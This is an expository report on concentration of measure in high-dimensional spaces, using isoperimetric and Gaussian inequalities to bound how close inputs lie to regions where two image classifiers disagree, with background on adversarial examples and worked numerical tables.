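# Concentration of measure and classifier disagreement in high-dimensional spaces

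## Classifiers, distances and what counts as a nearby disagreement

Many high-dimensional spaces have a property called concentration of measure. If a set holds half of the total probability, almost the whole space lies within a short distance of it. The mathematician Paul Lévy first noticed this on spheres. In 2018 several groups of computer scientists applied it to machine learning, hoping to explain why image classifiers fail on pictures that look identical to ones they classify correctly.

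If two classifiers agree on 99% of inputs, they disagree on the remaining 1%. In a space with concentration of measure, a set of that size lies close to nearly every point, so nearly every input has a close neighbour on which the two classifiers disagree. If one of them is the true labelling, the other mislabels that neighbour. This is a theorem for data spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. Much of the dispute over whether a robust image classifier can exist depends on whether photographs are spread out in anything like that way.

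### Images as points, classifiers as regions

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. An image of 32×32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and one of 224×224 pixels is a list of 150,528. If the numbers serve as coordinates, the image is a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is the length of the list. The possible images of a given size fill the unit cube in that space. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, sits in a cube of 3,072 dimensions. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28×28 greyscale, sits in one of 784. A point picked uniformly at random from either cube almost certainly looks like television static.

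A classifier is a function that assigns one label to every point of the cube, including points that look like static. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, treat it as a partition of the cube into disjoint regions, one per label, and ignore how confident the classifier is. If the classifier could answer "don't know", the regions with ordinary labels could be very small, and the guarantees would no longer apply to them. An attacker could still make the classifier fail by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

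The last ingredient is the data distribution, which determines how likely each kind of image is. The measure of a set of images is the probability that a random image from the distribution falls in the set. If a network scores 99% on a large, fresh test, the set of images it gets wrong has a measure of about 0.01. Measure matches volume when the data are uniform over the cube, which is one reason theorists like that case. For photographs, however, a region with a negligible share of the cube's volume could hold nearly all of the measure.

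### How far is "small"?

Three distances recur in this literature. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. The maximum distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. The Hamming distance is the number of coordinates that differ, regardless of how much. Different distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Brightening every value of a 3,072-number image by 0.01 gives a maximum distance of 0.01, a Euclidean distance of 0.55 and a Hamming distance of 3,072. Switching one value from 0 to 1 instead makes all three distances 1. A theorem about one distance may not hold for another, and Shafahi and colleagues found that the choice of distance can dramatically affect how much they could prove.

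These numbers need a scale for comparison, and the natural one is the typical distance between random points. We start with a standard Gaussian point, whose d coordinates are independent draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared length averages d, and the length is about √d. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7 in any high dimension, which is small compared with a length of about 55 for d = 3,072. The probability that the length differs from √d by more than a given percentage shrinks exponentially in d. Eisenbrand (2022) gives this bound in *Metric Embeddings Problem Set 3*.

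The unit cube behaves the same way. The squared difference between two numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two random points in the d-dimensional cube are about √(d/6) apart. No exact formula for the mean distance covers every dimension, but MathWorld's *Hypercube Line Picking* gives a lower bound of √d/3 and an upper bound that approaches √(d/6) as d grows.

| Coordinates (d) | Longest diagonal of the cube, √d | Typical distance between random points, √(d/6) |
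|---|---|---|
| 784 | 28 | 11.4 |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | 22.6 |
| 150,528 | 388 | 158 |

Here too the spread is tiny. In 3,072 dimensions about 95% of random pairs are between 22.1 and 23.1 apart.

Typical distances grow with d, so a fixed Euclidean distance gets relatively smaller as images get larger. Many papers avoid this problem by using the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared Euclidean distance divided by d. A change of 0.01 to every value has an MSE of 0.0001 at any resolution, but its Euclidean length grows from 0.55 with 3,072 coordinates to 3.9 with 150,528. For large images, "vulnerable at a fixed Euclidean distance" is therefore a much stronger claim than "vulnerable at a fixed MSE".

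The units used in the theorems can also be misleading. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that a perturbation of order 1/√d in a space where typical distances are about 1 is equivalent to one of order √d where typical distances are about d, as they are for Hamming distance between bit strings. The first shrinks as d increases while the second grows, but both are of order 1/√d relative to the typical distance.

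### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input a small distance from a data point, chosen so that the classifier mislabels it or labels it differently from the data point. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the standard illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture "Panda" but mislabels a copy that humans cannot distinguish from the original.

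In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs adversarial examples. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest Euclidean change that would produce that label without leaving the cube. The exact minimum is generally too hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. This method succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. For AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, the average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel value. Across 150,528 coordinates, that is a Euclidean distance of about 2.5, compared with 158 between random points in the cube. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their published sample an ostrich. Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated similar attacks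 the same year.

The word "chosen" in the definition matters. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". Random changes of similar size do far less damage. On one of the 2013 digit networks, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

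This left unexplained how a network that generalises well can fail right beside each image it gets right. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the failures have extremely low probability, so that a test set almost never contains one, and yet are dense "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near virtually every test case. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs appear. Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed that the failures occur because networks respond too linearly to their inputs. Concentration of measure is relevant to the 2013 guess because it shows how a rare set can lie near almost every point without being scattered like the rationals.

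### Three definitions

"Gets it wrong or changes its label" hides an ambiguity that matters once the subject is theorems. Write f for the classifier, c for the true labelling, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what each compares f(x′) with:

- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier gives the two inputs different labels. The truth plays no part.
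- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The label for the altered input differs from the true label of the original.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The label for the altered input is wrong for that input.

If the classifier labels the original correctly, so that f(x) = c(x), then the prediction change and corrupted instance conditions are equivalent. If the alteration does not change the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x), then the corrupted instance and error region conditions are equivalent. When both equalities hold, all three conditions are equivalent.

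The same paper has a toy problem in which they differ. Inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the distance is the number of flipped bits. Under the true rule, a string is positive when every bit on a certain list is 1, and a learning algorithm has to recover the list from examples.

Suppose the true list has 20 bits. The classic algorithm FIND-S starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a positive example. But only about one random string in a million is positive, so a training set of 7,232 strings almost never includes one, and the algorithm returns the full list. The resulting classifier errs on fewer than one string in a million. A typical string has about 50 zeros, 10 of them on the true list. The classifier outputs "positive" only after all 50 or so zeros are flipped, but flipping just the 10 on the true list causes an error, because the string is then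 positive and the classifier still outputs "negative". Measuring robustness by prediction change therefore overstates it by a factor of about five.

A second algorithm in the paper, the Swapping Algorithm, returns a list of at most 8 bits at the accuracy used in the experiments. If the true list is the same 20-bit one, about 4 flips make the short rule output "positive" while the true label stays negative, which counts under all three definitions. If the true list has 8 bits, both algorithms recover it exactly, so no string is misclassified and no number of flips produces an error. About 4 flips still change the prediction, but the true label changes too.

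| True list | Learned list | Flips for a prediction change | Flips for a corrupted instance | Flips to reach an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | all 100 bits | about 50 | about 50 | about 10 |
| 20 bits | 8 bits | about 4 | about 4 | about 4 |
| 8 bits | the same 8 bits | about 4 | about 4 | impossible |

A perfect classifier has no error-region adversarial examples but can have many prediction-change ones. Every classifier that uses at least two labels has boundaries between its regions, and a small change to an input near a boundary can change its label. If a theorem shows that almost every input is close to one with a different predicted label, the reason may only be that the classes are close to one another.

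For photographs, the three definitions are usually nearly equivalent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that practical classifiers are right about most inputs, and that imperceptible changes almost never alter what a picture shows. The second observation is an assumption about small distances only. A large enough change turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, and at such distances the definitions differ again. The labels researchers give each other's work can also mislead. Shafahi and colleagues state their definition in the corrupted-instance form, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues classify the same theorem as prediction change. The difference matters little because the theorem excludes misclassified points, and the two conditions agree on the rest.

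Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it alone guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. However, applying it requires the true label of an input nobody has labelled. Experimenters mostly use the original point's label instead, as in robust accuracy, which is the share of test points whose original label the classifier predicts at every input within a fixed distance. All three definitions require only that a suitable x′ exists, and finding it may be computationally infeasible.

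### The disagreement set

The error-region definition compares f(x′) with the true label c(x′) at a single point x′, but it still makes sense if c is replaced by any other classifier g. The disagreement set D of f and g is the set of inputs x with f(x) ≠ g(x). Here g might be another network, a later version of the same network, or a person sorting pictures by eye. When g is the true labelling, D is the error set E. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues allow that the "ground truth" for an image may just be a human's classification of it. Mahloujifar and colleagues state their main results for the error set and note that the proofs work equally well for any other "bad" set of inputs.

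Disagreement and error constrain each other only loosely. Two classifiers agree wherever both are right, so two networks that each err on 1% of inputs disagree on at most 2%. But low disagreement does not imply low error, since two networks can agree everywhere and make the same mistakes. A disagreement near x also does not show which classifier is wrong. If f and g agree at x and disagree at x′, at least one of them gives x′ a different label from x, but it may be either one, and the new label may be correct. In the bit-string example, the error came from the classifier that kept its old label when the true label changed.

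The 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues include a case of nearby disagreement between two networks, though they were designed for another purpose. The researchers trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training digits. The networks had test errors of 2% and 2.1%, so they disagreed on at most about 4% of the test digits. The researchers then altered each test digit, by an average of 0.062 per pixel, until the first network misclassified it. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of the altered digits, so the two networks disagreed on at least the other 94%. At least 94% of the original digits therefore had a disagreement nearby, at a typical Euclidean distance of about 1.7, compared with 11.4 between random points in the cube of possible images.

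That result came from a search against particular networks, and it leaves open whether the nearby disagreements are due to geometry or to something about the training. The geometric account uses the expansion of D, which is D together with all points within distance ε of it. An input has a disagreement within ε exactly when it lies in this expansion, so the share of such inputs is the expansion's measure. The question is then how fast the measure of a small set grows as ε increases.

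## Why almost every point is close to any set that is not tiny

The unit sphere in d dimensions is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. For d = 2 it is a circle, and for d = 3 it is the surface of a globe. If the data are uniform on the sphere, the measure of a set is its share of the surface area.

### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

A random point's height above the equator is its first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d (Vershynin, 2025, *High-Dimensional Probability*). The height averages zero, so its variance is 1/d. In 3,072 dimensions, its standard deviation is 0.018.

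The points at height x form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − x²), and the area near that height is proportional to (1 − x²)^((d − 3)/2). On a globe, where d = 3, the exponent is zero, so every height is equally likely, a fact that goes back to Archimedes. When d is large, the exponent is large too, so very little of the area lies at heights noticeably different from zero. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) shows that √d times the height approximately follows the standard normal distribution, with an error of order 1/d. In 3,072 dimensions, 95% of the area therefore lies at heights between −0.035 and 0.035, compared with 3.5% on a globe.

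Any point can serve as the north pole, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. Each point is still 90° away from the equator of which it is the pole, but the few points far from an equator differ from one equator to another.

### Caps expand least

The southern hemisphere has measure one half. Expanding it by ε adds a band just north of the equator, and in high dimensions that band contains nearly all of the northern hemisphere's area. Distances here are along the surface and in radians, so ε = 0.1 is 5.7°, while two random points are typically about 90° apart.

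| Dimension d | Share of the sphere within 0.1 (5.7°) of a hemisphere | Distance at which the share reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.2% | 88° |
| 3 | 55.0% | 79° |
| 10 | 61.5% | 43° |
| 100 | 84.0% | 13° |
| 784 | 99.74% | 4.8° |
| 3,072 | all but 1 part in 70 million | 2.4° |
| 150,528 | all but about 10⁻³²⁹ | 0.34° |

Concentration is negligible on a circle or a globe. A hemisphere has to expand most of the way to the opposite pole before it covers 99% of the globe.

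By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, a spherical cap has the smallest expansion of all sets with the same measure, whatever the value of ε. A cap is the set of all points within some angle of a centre, so a hemisphere is a cap of 90°. The shares in the table are therefore minimums for every set that holds half the sphere. A set expands outward from its boundary, and a cap has the shortest boundary for its area. If the same area were split into thousands of small pieces, the total boundary would be much longer and the expansion would cover the sphere sooner.

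By the isoperimetric theorem for ordinary space, the ball has the least surface area of all bodies with a given volume. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, explains that this is the small-ε case of a statement about expanding a body by a distance ε. He attributes the first impression that large values of ε are uninteresting to an intuition that works only in up to three dimensions.

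For calculations, most papers replace the exact area by a formula. The version in Shafahi and colleagues is that the expansion of a hemisphere has measure at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, trace this type of bound to a 1986 book by Vitali Milman and Gideon Schechtman, and they have two complaints about it. At ε = 0 it gives 0.37, although a hemisphere obviously covers half. And the original has d − 2 in the exponent, where d would be neater. They prove that for d of 3 or more the measure is at least

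1 − ½ · exp(−dε²/2),

which is stronger than either older form. The exponential comes from the shrinking circles of latitude. At latitude θ the sphere's cross-section has radius cos θ, its area is proportional to cos θ raised to the power d − 2, and cos θ is at most exp(−θ²/2). In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the new bound leaves at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ of the sphere uncovered. The exact figure is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound is too cautious by a factor of about seven, which hardly matters at that scale.

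All these results also hold for straight-line distance, because the straight line between two points on the sphere is never longer than the route along the surface.

### The Gaussian inequality

A cleaner theorem exists for the standard Gaussian distribution. Write Φ(z) for the probability that any one of its coordinates is at most z. Then Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(2.33) = 0.99 and Φ(−2.33) = 0.01. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a position, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. In the 1970s Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, and separately Christer Borell, proved that for any set A

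measure of the ε-expansion of A ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(measure of A) + ε).

*Extremal Lipschitz functions in the deviation inequalities from the mean* (2012) notes that half-spaces are the sets that expand least. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, for example all points whose first coordinate is at most a. This example has measure Φ(a), since the other coordinates can take any value. Expanding it by ε moves the boundary to a + ε, so its measure becomes Φ(a + ε), which equals the right-hand side of the inequality.

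One proof that half-spaces are the worst case for the Gaussian starts from Lévy's theorem, which shows that caps are the worst case on the sphere. Take a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, with N far larger than d, and keep only the first d coordinates of a random point. As N grows, those coordinates turn into independent standard normal draws, and a cap centred on one of their axes turns into a half-space. Dropping coordinates never makes two points further apart, so every point in a set's expansion on the sphere lands in the matching expansion in d dimensions. The worst case therefore carries over from caps to half-spaces. The monograph *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) gives the boundary version of the theorem, which states that half-spaces have the smallest surface measure for their Gaussian volume and that no other sets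 match them.

Suppose a half-space and a ball centered at the origin in 3,072 dimensions each have Gaussian measure 0.01. Expanding both by 2.33 increases the half-space's measure to 0.50 and the ball's to about 0.83. The ball gains more because a Gaussian point's distance from the origin has a standard deviation of only 0.7, so the expansion adds more than three standard deviations to the ball's radius.

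The inequality does not contain d. In any number of dimensions, expanding a set of measure one half by 2.33 brings it to at least 99%, and expanding a set of measure 1% by 4.65 does the same. This is unsurprising in one dimension, where an interval of length 4.65 can cover practically the whole bell curve. But the typical distance between two random points grows with d. It is about √(2d), or 78 in 3,072 dimensions, because the points differ in every coordinate and all those differences add to the distance. Moving a point into a half-space requires changing only one coordinate, by two or three units. Half-spaces are the hardest sets of their measure to reach, so every other set of the same measure is at least as close to most points in this sense.

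### From the Gaussian to the cube

The cube needs a different approach because it has no single family of worst-case shapes. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the shape with the smallest expansion depends on both its volume and ε. They therefore derive a result for the cube from the Gaussian one, using a method adapted from the mathematician Michel Ledoux.

1. Apply Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian point. Each result is uniform between 0 and 1, so the new point is uniform in the cube.
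2. The slope of Φ is the height of the bell curve, which never exceeds 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The map therefore shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5.
3. Take a set A in the cube and let α be the number for which Φ(α) is its volume. The Gaussian points that land in A form a set B with the same measure.
4. Expand B by √(2π)ε. By the Gaussian inequality, the result has measure at least Φ(α + √(2π)ε).
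5. Map the expanded set into the cube. Because distances shrink by at least √(2π), every point of it lands within ε of A.

So the ε-expansion of A has volume at least Φ(α + √(2π)ε). If A fills half the cube, α is 0, and an expansion of 0.93 is enough to cover at least 99% of the volume. If A fills only 1%, an expansion of 1.86 is enough. Random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are typically about 22.6 apart, so these expansions are 4% and 8% of the typical distance between points. In 150,528 dimensions, they are 0.6% and 1.2%.

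The Gaussian argument gives a distance of 0.93, and no other proof could reduce it by much. Consider the half of the cube where the coordinates average at most ½. The sum of many independent coordinates is close to normal, and the position of a random point along the cube's long diagonal has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29. Expanding this half to reach 99% of the cube therefore takes a distance of at least 0.67, so the true worst-case distance is between 0.67 and 0.93.

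The method also works for the maximum distance and gives the same bound, Φ(α + √(2π)ε), but the bound is almost useless there because a maximum distance of 0.93 allows nearly any change to every coordinate. No proof could give a bound that improves with d for all sets, because the half of the cube where the first coordinate is at most ½ expands by 0.1 to cover 60% of the cube for every d. Two random points in a high-dimensional cube are also nearly 1 apart in maximum distance. The cube therefore has essentially no concentration under the maximum distance, even though it has strong concentration under another distance.

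How far a set must expand to cover most points depends as much on how the points are distributed as on the distances between them. Suppose that all d coordinates of a random point are equal, so that the points lie along the cube's long diagonal and have only one degree of freedom. In 3,072 dimensions, the root-mean-square distance between two such points is 22.6, the same as for points spread through the whole cube. But half of the diagonal has to expand by 27 to cover 99% of it, compared with 0.93 when the points fill the cube.

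### Changing a few coordinates

Concentration also appears in spaces with no geometry in the usual sense. Let each of d coordinates be an independent random draw from anything at all (bits, letters, pixel values), and let the distance be the Hamming distance. Talagrand proves that the share of points within k changes of a set A is at least

1 − exp(−k²/d) / (measure of A).

He proves this by induction, adding one coordinate at a time. There are two ways to get from a point to A. One is to keep the new coordinate's value and reach the slice of A with that value. The other is to change that coordinate, which uses one change, and then reach whichever slice is most convenient. The proof bounds the number of changes needed for the better option.

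Another argument makes it easier to see why about √d changes are enough. Let h be the Hamming distance from a random point to A. Changing one coordinate changes h by at most 1, and Colin McDiarmid's inequality applies to every such function of independent coordinates. The probability that h is below its mean by b or more is at most exp(−2b²/d), and the same limit applies to h being above its mean by b or more. Since h is zero on A, the probability that h is below its mean by the full value of the mean is at least the measure of A. If the mean were too large, this probability would exceed McDiarmid's limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this to show that the mean of h is at most √(d · ln(1/measure of A)/2). The limit on exceeding the mean then restricts how many points lie much further from A than the mean distance.

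With 3,072 coordinates and a set of measure one half, the average distance to the set is at most 33 changes, and 99% of points are within 117. Talagrand reaches the same bound with a refined version of the induction. For fair coin flips, an older theorem by Lawrence Harper shows that the exact worst case is the set of strings with at most half ones, where 99% of points are within about 65 changes. The general bound is less than twice that, and it holds for any independent coordinates. For comparison, √3,072 is about 55, and two random bit strings of this length differ in about 1,536 places.

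### The concentration function and Lévy families

All four results have the same form, which can be expressed with one function. The concentration function α(ε) of a space is the largest share of the space that can lie outside the ε-expansion of a set of measure at least one half. (This α is unrelated to the number α in the cube formula.) A space has concentration of measure when α(ε) is close to zero at a distance ε that is small for that space. The table lists the bounds so far and their guarantees in 3,072 dimensions.

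| Space and distance | α(ε) is at most | Expansion that takes half to 99% | Typical distance | Expansion as a share of typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, along the surface | ½·exp(−dε²/2) | 0.050 | 1.57 | 3.2% |
| Gaussian, Euclidean | 1 − Φ(ε) | 2.33 | 78.4 | 3.0% |
| Cube, Euclidean | 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε) | 0.93 | 22.6 | 4.1% |
| Fair bits, Hamming | 2·exp(−ε²/d) | 128 | 1,536 | 8.3% |

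The raw expansions range from 0.05 to 128, but relative to typical distances they are all small and of the same order. If each distance is rescaled so that typical distances stay near 1 as d grows, every row takes the form

α(ε) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂ε²d),

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that do not depend on d. A sequence of spaces with this property is a normal Lévy family, or in this report simply a Lévy family. For the sphere both constants can be ½. The distance needed for any fixed coverage then shrinks like 1/√d.

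Mahloujifar and colleagues list further examples, including the rotations of d-dimensional space and the orderings of d objects. The orderings are notable because their positions are not independent. Once one object is in first place, no other can be. Vershynin adds a broad class of bell-shaped distributions, those whose negative log density curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola in every direction. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that "natural" spaces are more likely to be Lévy families than not. That may be fair for the spaces that mathematicians like to study, but the claim needs checking for any particular distribution, as the diagonal of the cube shows.

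### Expanding twice

The concentration function describes sets that hold at least half of the space, but the sets of interest may hold 1% or less. Lévy's theorem and the Gaussian inequality apply directly to small sets. For other spaces, the worst-case shapes may be unknown, but a short argument from Mahloujifar and colleagues covers small sets using only the concentration function.

Let A be a small set, and let ε₁ be large enough that α(ε₁) is less than the measure of A. Then the ε₁-expansion of A covers more than half the space. Suppose it does not, and let S be the set of points further than ε₁ from A. S then has measure at least one half, so by the definition of the concentration function, the ε₁-expansion of S leaves out at most α(ε₁) of the space. That is less than the measure of A, so the expansion of S must contain some point of A. That point is within ε₁ of a point of S, which contradicts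 the definition of S.

The expanded set covers more than half the space, so expanding it again by ε₂ leaves at most α(ε₂) of the space uncovered. Every point in the final set is within ε₁ + ε₂ of A.

If a set covers 1% of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the bound from Aubrun and colleagues guarantees that expanding it by just over 0.050 covers more than half the sphere, and expanding it by another 0.050 covers 99%. The total is 0.101, or 5.8°, compared with 4.8° from Lévy's theorem. The difference comes entirely from using a simple formula for α instead of the exact areas, so the two-step argument does not increase the distance here.

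A bound on α from another source can replace an isoperimetric theorem here. McDiarmid's inequality gives one for independent coordinates. For the sphere, Klartag derives one directly from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, an 1887 result about the volumes of sets in Euclidean space.

In a Lévy family, the first expansion has to be slightly more than

√(ln(k₁ / measure of A) / (k₂d)).

The required distance depends on the measure of A only through the square root of a logarithm, so it is not much larger for very small sets than for moderately small ones. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a set with 1% of the area needs a first expansion of 2.9°, and a set 10,000 times smaller needs 5.3°. If the measure of A falls more slowly than exponentially as d grows, the distance still shrinks to zero.

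A set that is far from most points must therefore be extremely small. For example, a cap with a radius of 45° is more than 45° away from half the sphere, the hemisphere opposite the cap's centre. On a globe, such a cap covers 15% of the area. In 3,072 dimensions, it can be that far from half the sphere only because it covers less than 10⁻⁴⁶² of the area. A disagreement set of measure 0.01 is far too large to be that far from half the sphere.

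## From a small disagreement to a disagreement near almost every point

Let f and g be two classifiers on standard Gaussian data in d dimensions, and let δ be the measure of their disagreement set D. The points with a disagreement within distance ε make up the ε-expansion of D, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applied to D, gives the central theorem:

share of points with a disagreement within ε ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + ε).

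The argument depends on f and g only through δ. It holds for any number of labels, and one classifier could be a neural network and the other a lookup table.

Several papers contain nearly all of this argument. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that their proofs cover any "bad" set of inputs, so replacing the truth with a second classifier gives the two-classifier version. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the Gaussian inequality to a single classifier's error set and bounds the distance from the median point to the nearest error. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) starts from two classifiers that disagree with probability at most δ, but it proves that one small perturbation usually changes both labels. Disagreement between the classifiers weakens that bound.

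The idea of comparing two classifiers is older than these theorems. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) analysed adversarial examples by comparing a predictor with an "oracle" such as human eyes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) put the idea into words most clearly in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They argue that the labelling function in people's heads and the one a network learns largely agree but are not identical, so an attacker can search for inputs where they differ. An ordinary test set measures whether the two functions agree in most cases, but checking whether they agree in all cases requires an active search. Fort and Lakshminarayanan offer this as a hypothesis about why attacks exist and give no geometric argument for it, which the theorem does for Gaussian data.

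### How near the disagreements are

Suppose the aim is to cover all but a share γ of the points. Solving the bound for ε gives

ε = |Φ⁻¹(δ)| + |Φ⁻¹(γ)|

when δ and γ are both below one half. The first term is the distance that covers half of all points, and the second is the extra distance needed for the rest. If f and g disagree on 1% of inputs, half of all points are within 2.33 of a disagreement and 99% are within 4.65.

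To judge whether 4.65 is small, Fawzi and colleagues compare such distances with √d, the typical length of a data point. (As percentages of the distance between two random points, they are lower by a factor of √2.)

| Disagreement δ | Half of all points are within | 99% of points are within | The two distances as a share of typical length, d = 3,072 | The same, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
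| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 | 2.3% and 6.5% | 0.3% and 0.9% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 4.2% and 8.4% | 0.6% and 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 | 5.6% and 9.8% | 0.8% and 1.4% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 8.6% and 12.8% | 1.2% and 1.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 | 10.8% and 15.0% | 1.5% and 2.1% |

The percentages also give the change per coordinate. A perturbation of length 4.65 spread equally over 3,072 coordinates changes each one by 0.084 standard deviations. Spread over 150,528 coordinates, it changes each one by 0.012.

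The formula for ε is symmetric in δ and γ, so the table still holds when the two are swapped. If a disagreement set containing one point in a million comes within 7.08 of 99% of points, then a disagreement set containing 1% of points comes within 7.08 of all but one point in a million. In effect, two sets that are far apart cannot both be large.

Down the table, δ falls by a factor of 100 million while the distance for half of all points rises from 1.28 to 6.00. This is because the tail of the bell curve shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2) at distance t from the centre, so the distance grows roughly like √(2 ln(1/δ)). This approximation overestimates the distance, giving 3.03 instead of 2.33 at 1% and 5.26 instead of 4.75 at one in a million, but the relative error keeps shrinking as δ falls further.

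Doubling the distance multiplies ln(1/δ) by about four, so δ has to fall to roughly its fourth power. The exact reductions are smaller than this rule gives, but still very large. To double the guaranteed distance for the median point from 2.33 to 4.65, the disagreement between f and g would have to fall from 1% of inputs to 1.6 in a million, a factor of about 6,000. Doubling the distance again to 9.31 requires a δ of about 7 × 10⁻²¹.

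The problem is worse at higher resolution. For the median point to be a tenth of the typical length away from any disagreement, δ must be at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in 3,072 dimensions. In 150,528 dimensions, the limit is about 10⁻³²⁹, which is too small for any test to establish by sampling.

The average distance to a set has a similar bound to the median distance. Mahloujifar and colleagues compute the average by adding up, over all values of ε, the share of points that the expansion has not yet reached. With t = |Φ⁻¹(δ)| and φ(t) the height of the bell curve at t, the Gaussian bound makes the average at most t(1 − δ) + φ(t). For δ = 1%, both bounds are about 2.33.

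Estimating δ is easier than estimating an error rate because it needs no true labels, only a count of how often the two classifiers differ on fresh data. If they differ on 100 of 10,000 inputs, the usual 95% confidence interval for δ is 0.8% to 1.2%. The corresponding distance for the median point falls only from 2.41 to 2.26 as δ rises across this interval, so a rough estimate of δ is good enough, provided that the sample contains some disagreements.

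### Two linear classifiers

The theorem covers the worst possible pair of classifiers, but ordinary pairs can disagree at points much closer to the data. Linear classifiers are simple enough that this distance can be calculated exactly.

A linear classifier labels each point by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. Let f and g be two linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin at a small angle θ to each other. Their labels depend only on the two directions perpendicular to the boundaries, so the other d − 2 dimensions can be ignored. In the remaining plane, the boundaries are two lines crossing at the origin, and f and g disagree in the two thin, opposite wedges between them.

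The Gaussian distribution looks the same from every direction, so the angle of a random point in this plane is uniform. The wedges take up 2θ of the full 2π, so the two classifiers disagree with probability θ/π. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) uses the same formula for points on a sphere. A disagreement of 1% corresponds to an angle of 1.8°.

*Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) proves that shifting one boundary away from the origin cannot bring the disagreement below θ/π, where θ is the angle between the boundaries. So if the classifiers disagree on 1% of inputs and at least one boundary passes through the origin, the angle is at most 1.8°.

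A double wedge this thin is nearly a straight line. The distance from a random point to that line is the absolute value of a single Gaussian coordinate, whose median is 0.67. The wedge's small width reduces the median distance to a disagreement to 0.66, compared with the theorem's upper bound of 2.33. For 99% of points, the distance is at most 2.56, compared with a bound of 4.65.

The gap arises because the wedge runs through the middle of the data, while the hardest set to reach is a half-space at the edge. A pair of classifiers can meet the bound exactly. For example, if g always answers "no" and f answers "yes" only when the first coordinate is below −2.33, they disagree on 1% of inputs. Those inputs form a half-space, and the median distance to it is 2.33.

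The same 1% can be arranged in many other ways.

| Where f and g disagree (1% of inputs in each case) | Half of all points are within | 99% of points are within |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a flat boundary, the worst case | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| On the inputs closest to the origin, d = 3,072 | 1.64 | 3.29 |
| In the wedge between two linear classifiers | 0.66 | 2.56 |
| In parallel stripes 0.01 wide, one unit apart | 0.25 | 0.49 |

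For robustness, a half-space is therefore the best shape that a 1% disagreement can have.

In the linear example, the wedge lies along both boundaries, so a point's distance to a disagreement is almost the same as its distance to f's boundary, which has a median of 0.67. To reach a disagreement, the point has to cross one boundary and stop before the other. The gap between the boundaries is only about 0.02 at a typical place along the wedge, so a point that moves a little further gets a new label from both classifiers, and they agree again.

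### At least one disagreement, not many

If two classifiers have a small disagreement, the theorem guarantees that most inputs have at least one point in a small neighbourhood where the classifiers disagree. It does not guarantee such a point near every input, or many of them near any one input.

Some inputs are far from any disagreement. If f and g disagree only where the first coordinate is below −2.33, an input whose first coordinate is 10 is 12.33 from the nearest disagreement. Such inputs are extremely rare, but a Gaussian coordinate can be arbitrarily large, so no finite ε covers every point.

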